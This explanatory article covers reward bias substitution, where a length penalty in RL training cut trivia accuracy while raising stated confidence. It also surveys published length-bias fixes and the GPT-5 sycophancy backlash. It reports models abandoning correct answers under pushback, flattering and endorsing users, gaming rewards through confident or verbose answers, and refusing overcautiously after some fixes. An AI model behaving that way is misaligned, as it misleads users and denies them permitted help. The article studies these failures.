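Penalising length can shorten a model's answers but also make it overconfident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one rewarded feature shifts optimisation pressure onto another. A successful fix can also remove something users liked, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5.

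### A length penalty that damaged accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. A Skywork reward model scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each penalty level.

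They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia, each model had to write its own answer and state how likely the answer was to be correct.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
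| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The heaviest penalty lowered trivia accuracy by 15 points, while the models' stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and judged the penalty a success. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. The chance that a model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% is no better than chance. Before any of this training, the model had scored 56% on the trivia with an average confidence of 81%, so reinforcement learning without the penalty did no such damage.

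The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. Stating a higher probability can't make an answer wrong, so a shift towards confidence doesn't explain most of the harm. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether the penalised models earned more of their reward by sounding confident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected damage than that it shifts models towards confidence.

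The size of the damage is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy under the heaviest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The changes in accuracy and confidence under the lighter penalty could be due to chance.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly. The original model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected, which left little room for an increase.

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It limited training answers to 256 tokens, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer shortens thousand-token answers. Cutting padding from very long answers may well be safer than cutting words from fairly short ones.

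### How the pressure moves

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because models tend to write more when they are unsure, and a phrase like "I'm not certain, but" uses up tokens. The reward model in this experiment also gives hedged answers much lower scores, so a model that drops the phrase reduces its length penalty and gets a higher score from the reward model.

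Removing a reward for length can have a similar effect even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for a long answer and 0.2 for a confident one. In the base policy, half the answers are long and half are confident, but 80% of long answers are hedged and 80% of short ones are confident. With an optimisation pressure of 5, ideal training produces an assistant with 72% long answers and 55% confident ones.

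If the developer removes the 0.3 points for length, the share of long answers falls to 36%, but the share of confident answers rises to 73%. Long answers were more often hedged, so the reward for length had partly cancelled the reward for confidence. If length and confidence had been unrelated in the base policy, 73% of answers would have been confident both before and after the change.

### Five possible outcomes

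Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing the assistant trained with it to the assistant trained without it. They ask whether the answers' true quality changed, and whether any unwanted feature changed apart from the one the fix targeted:

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with side effects |
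| The same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They classify the heaviest length penalty as harmful substitution because confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell. They would have classified it as neutral if they had measured quality with MMLU.

"Changed" covers a change in either direction, so a length penalty that also reduced flattery would count as a success with side effects, even though most developers would welcome that result.

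### Why stored answers can't reveal the outcome

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of stored answers, for example by measuring how often it picks the better answer or how closely its scores follow answer length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no such measurement can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every stored answer.

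Their proof uses a simplified reward model that adds up length, another unwanted feature and true quality. If the developer removes the reward for length, ideal training has these effects:

change in the other feature = −k × (covariance of length and that feature in the base policy)

change in true quality = −k × (covariance of length and true quality in the base policy)

Both changes depend on the base policy, which a test on stored answers never examines. If the other feature is confidence, four assistants trained with the same corrected reward model could end up with four different outcomes:

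| In the base policy, longer answers tend to be | Result of removing the reward for length |
|---|---|
| Worse, with the same confidence | Success |
| Worse and less confident | Success with side effects |
| Slightly better and less confident | Harmful substitution |
| Better, with the same confidence | Overcorrection |

The proof has an exception when the stored answers come from the assistant's own base policy and the developer knows k. The developer can then reweight those answers to estimate what the trained assistant will do, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely gives.

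Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction happens to halve every score, the ranking stays the same, but training changes as if k had been halved. In the worked example, the share of answers with headings would fall from 92% to 77%.

Developers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring the newly trained assistant's true quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different base policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

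### Published fixes, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied part of this advice to two published corrections for length. One removes a direction from the reward model's activations, and the other is Huang and colleagues' calibration. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model, before and after correction.

As in Fein and colleagues' test, the calibration almost eliminated the overall correlation between length and score. The table gives the correlations among answers to the same prompt, where the calibration did much worse:

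| Reward model | Correlation in chat, before → after | Correlation in maths, before → after | Win rate of the calibrated choices in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 → +0.05 | +0.30 → +0.02 | 50.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | +0.03 → +0.15 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 → −0.07 | +0.02 → +0.11 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → +0.13 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → +0.07 | 51.2% |

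After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers in chat and longer ones in maths. Two of them picked significantly worse answers in chat than before. The Allen AI model's accuracy in maths also fell, from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction worked better overall, although it did poorly in chat with the Allen AI model.

The win rates are within two points of 50%, and response length alone can still shift them despite AlpacaEval's adjustment for it. Huang and colleagues had reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points from using calibrated scores for DPO. The re-test used the method's default strength without tuning it for each reward model, and Lamparth and Fein had helped develop the rival method. The results still suggest that a correction can work for one reward model and fail for another. Lamparth and colleagues didn't track other traits in this test, so they can't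 tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a fix improved answers without causing other problems. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve reported better answers but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out side effects or substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the fix's effect on the quality of an assistant's answers. None of the 30 measured whether the trained assistant had become more confident.

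Two of the five failures involved a common remedy, balancing the training data so that longer answers aren't preferred more often. When Bu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), an automated judge preferred the resulting assistant's answers in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected assistant's in 45%. The corrected assistant's answers averaged 125 tokens, shorter than the 198-token average before preference training.

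Other fixes seem to have encouraged refusals. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao and colleagues found overcautious refusals in models trained with a length penalty, though they didn't compare how often unpenalised models refused. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave less weight to training pairs that led a reward model to rely on style. The reward model's accuracy on one set of harmless requests fell by 44 points. In some of those pairs, a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, so giving them less weight also weakened the evidence that refusing was wrong.

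The survey applies a strict standard and doesn't show that most fixes fail. No list of traits can be complete, so even a developer who follows all the advice can claim only that no substitution occurred among the traits they measured.

Lamparth and colleagues also compare averages, which could hide the problem a developer is trying to fix. For example, an assistant might use fewer headings in study guides and more in quick answers while its overall rate stays the same. Testing the trained assistant on paired requests would reveal that change.

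### Shorter answers may be more agreeable

A length penalty could also encourage some kinds of sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that Cheng and colleagues had collected from eight models. Each answer was to a Reddit post whose readers had blamed the writer. Answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Telling someone they did nothing wrong may take fewer words than explaining what they did wrong.

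At roughly four characters per token, that difference would be worth about 2.5 points under the heaviest penalty in the experiment. A developer who penalises length that strongly might therefore teach an assistant to take the user's side. Sycophancy did not increase significantly in the experiment, but the only test was whether models gave in to pushback, which could have missed a change in how they judge people's conduct.

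The link may depend on how researchers measure agreement. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, the verdict was not reliably related to the length of the full answer. The link can also be in the opposite direction. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to exploit a reward for either sycophancy or verbosity increased both.

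### How users reacted to GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had deliberately made less sycophantic, and withdrew GPT-4o and other earlier models from ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, OpenAI said sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI's launch post, quoted by Dataconomy, called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said it used fewer unnecessary emojis.

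OpenAI also deliberately traded one trait for another. Fast Company reports that GPT-5 gives vague or high-level answers to some potentially harmful questions instead of refusing them.

Many users disliked GPT-5's manner and called it cold. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes complaints that answers had become shorter and less engaging even for simple questions, where a short answer is often enough.

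Besides the change in tone, users complained that GPT-5 was slower and allowed fewer prompts, and some suspected that OpenAI was shortening answers to save money. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose work routines had broken, and others who thought ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Some users felt the loss of GPT-4o personally. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

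The lack of warning made this worse. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, cited another commentator's view that the issue was ethically complicated, because ChatGPT should be more careful about giving life advice, but suddenly losing a model could be painful for someone who already relied on it for that. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software.

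OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after its withdrawal, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. According to Futurism, the earlier models came back for paying customers.

In mid-August OpenAI also changed GPT-5, which it said had "felt too formal", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that GPT-5 would say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

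That claim depends on what the tests measured. For example, the padded answer about the Berlin Wall also opens by praising the question, but a test of whether a model accepts false claims would not measure that praise.

OpenAI also introduced four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* reports that OpenAI was working towards letting users adjust ChatGPT's personality. Such choices let people have warmth if they want it, without imposing it on everyone. But they can also create new excesses. OpenAI later traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for the Nerdy personality.

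### Did users miss warmth or flattery?

Tangermann describes the update as OpenAI giving in to pressure. A comment in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, goes further and compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that stopped supplying its addicts, then "caved" when they protested. On this view, users' anger was a sign of how much harm GPT-4o had done.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some support for that view, since people trusted the assistant that endorsed their behaviour and sometimes called it objective. Users who miss a sycophantic model may believe they miss its good advice. In remarks quoted by Fast Company, Altman raised a similar worry about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away" from their long-term well-being.

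But people can want a friendly assistant without wanting one that always agrees. In the same experiments, a warmer tone didn't significantly change how people judged their own disputes, whereas endorsement did. Someone going through a bad time can reasonably prefer a kind answer to a curt one with the same content. The complaints about speed, prompt limits and broken routines had nothing to do with praise.

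Evaluators for Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, only slightly preferred GPT-4o, choosing it in 48% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI called GPT-4o a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 a "polite professional", but evaluators marked both down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet. That suggests they wanted more natural conversation, which neither praise nor formality provides. This comparison can't measure how it feels to lose a model after months of use, and the people who posted on Reddit may have been unusually attached to GPT-4o.

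Both explanations are probably true of some users, but the public reaction can't show how many users each one fits, because OpenAI simultaneously changed the model's tone, its answer length and which models people could choose. Whether GPT-5 was an overcorrection also depends on how much warmth matters to quality. It was at least partly one if warmth is part of a good answer, but if warmth is only a pleasant extra, a less sycophantic model could be a success even though some people disliked it.

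A better test would offer former GPT-4o users three versions of the same model: one that is warm and corrects their mistakes, one that is warm and agrees with them, and one that is formal and corrects them. If most people were happy with the first, they had missed the warmth, but if they kept choosing the second, they had missed the agreement. The researchers would have to check that the two correcting versions were equally accurate, because training a model to sound warmer can introduce errors.
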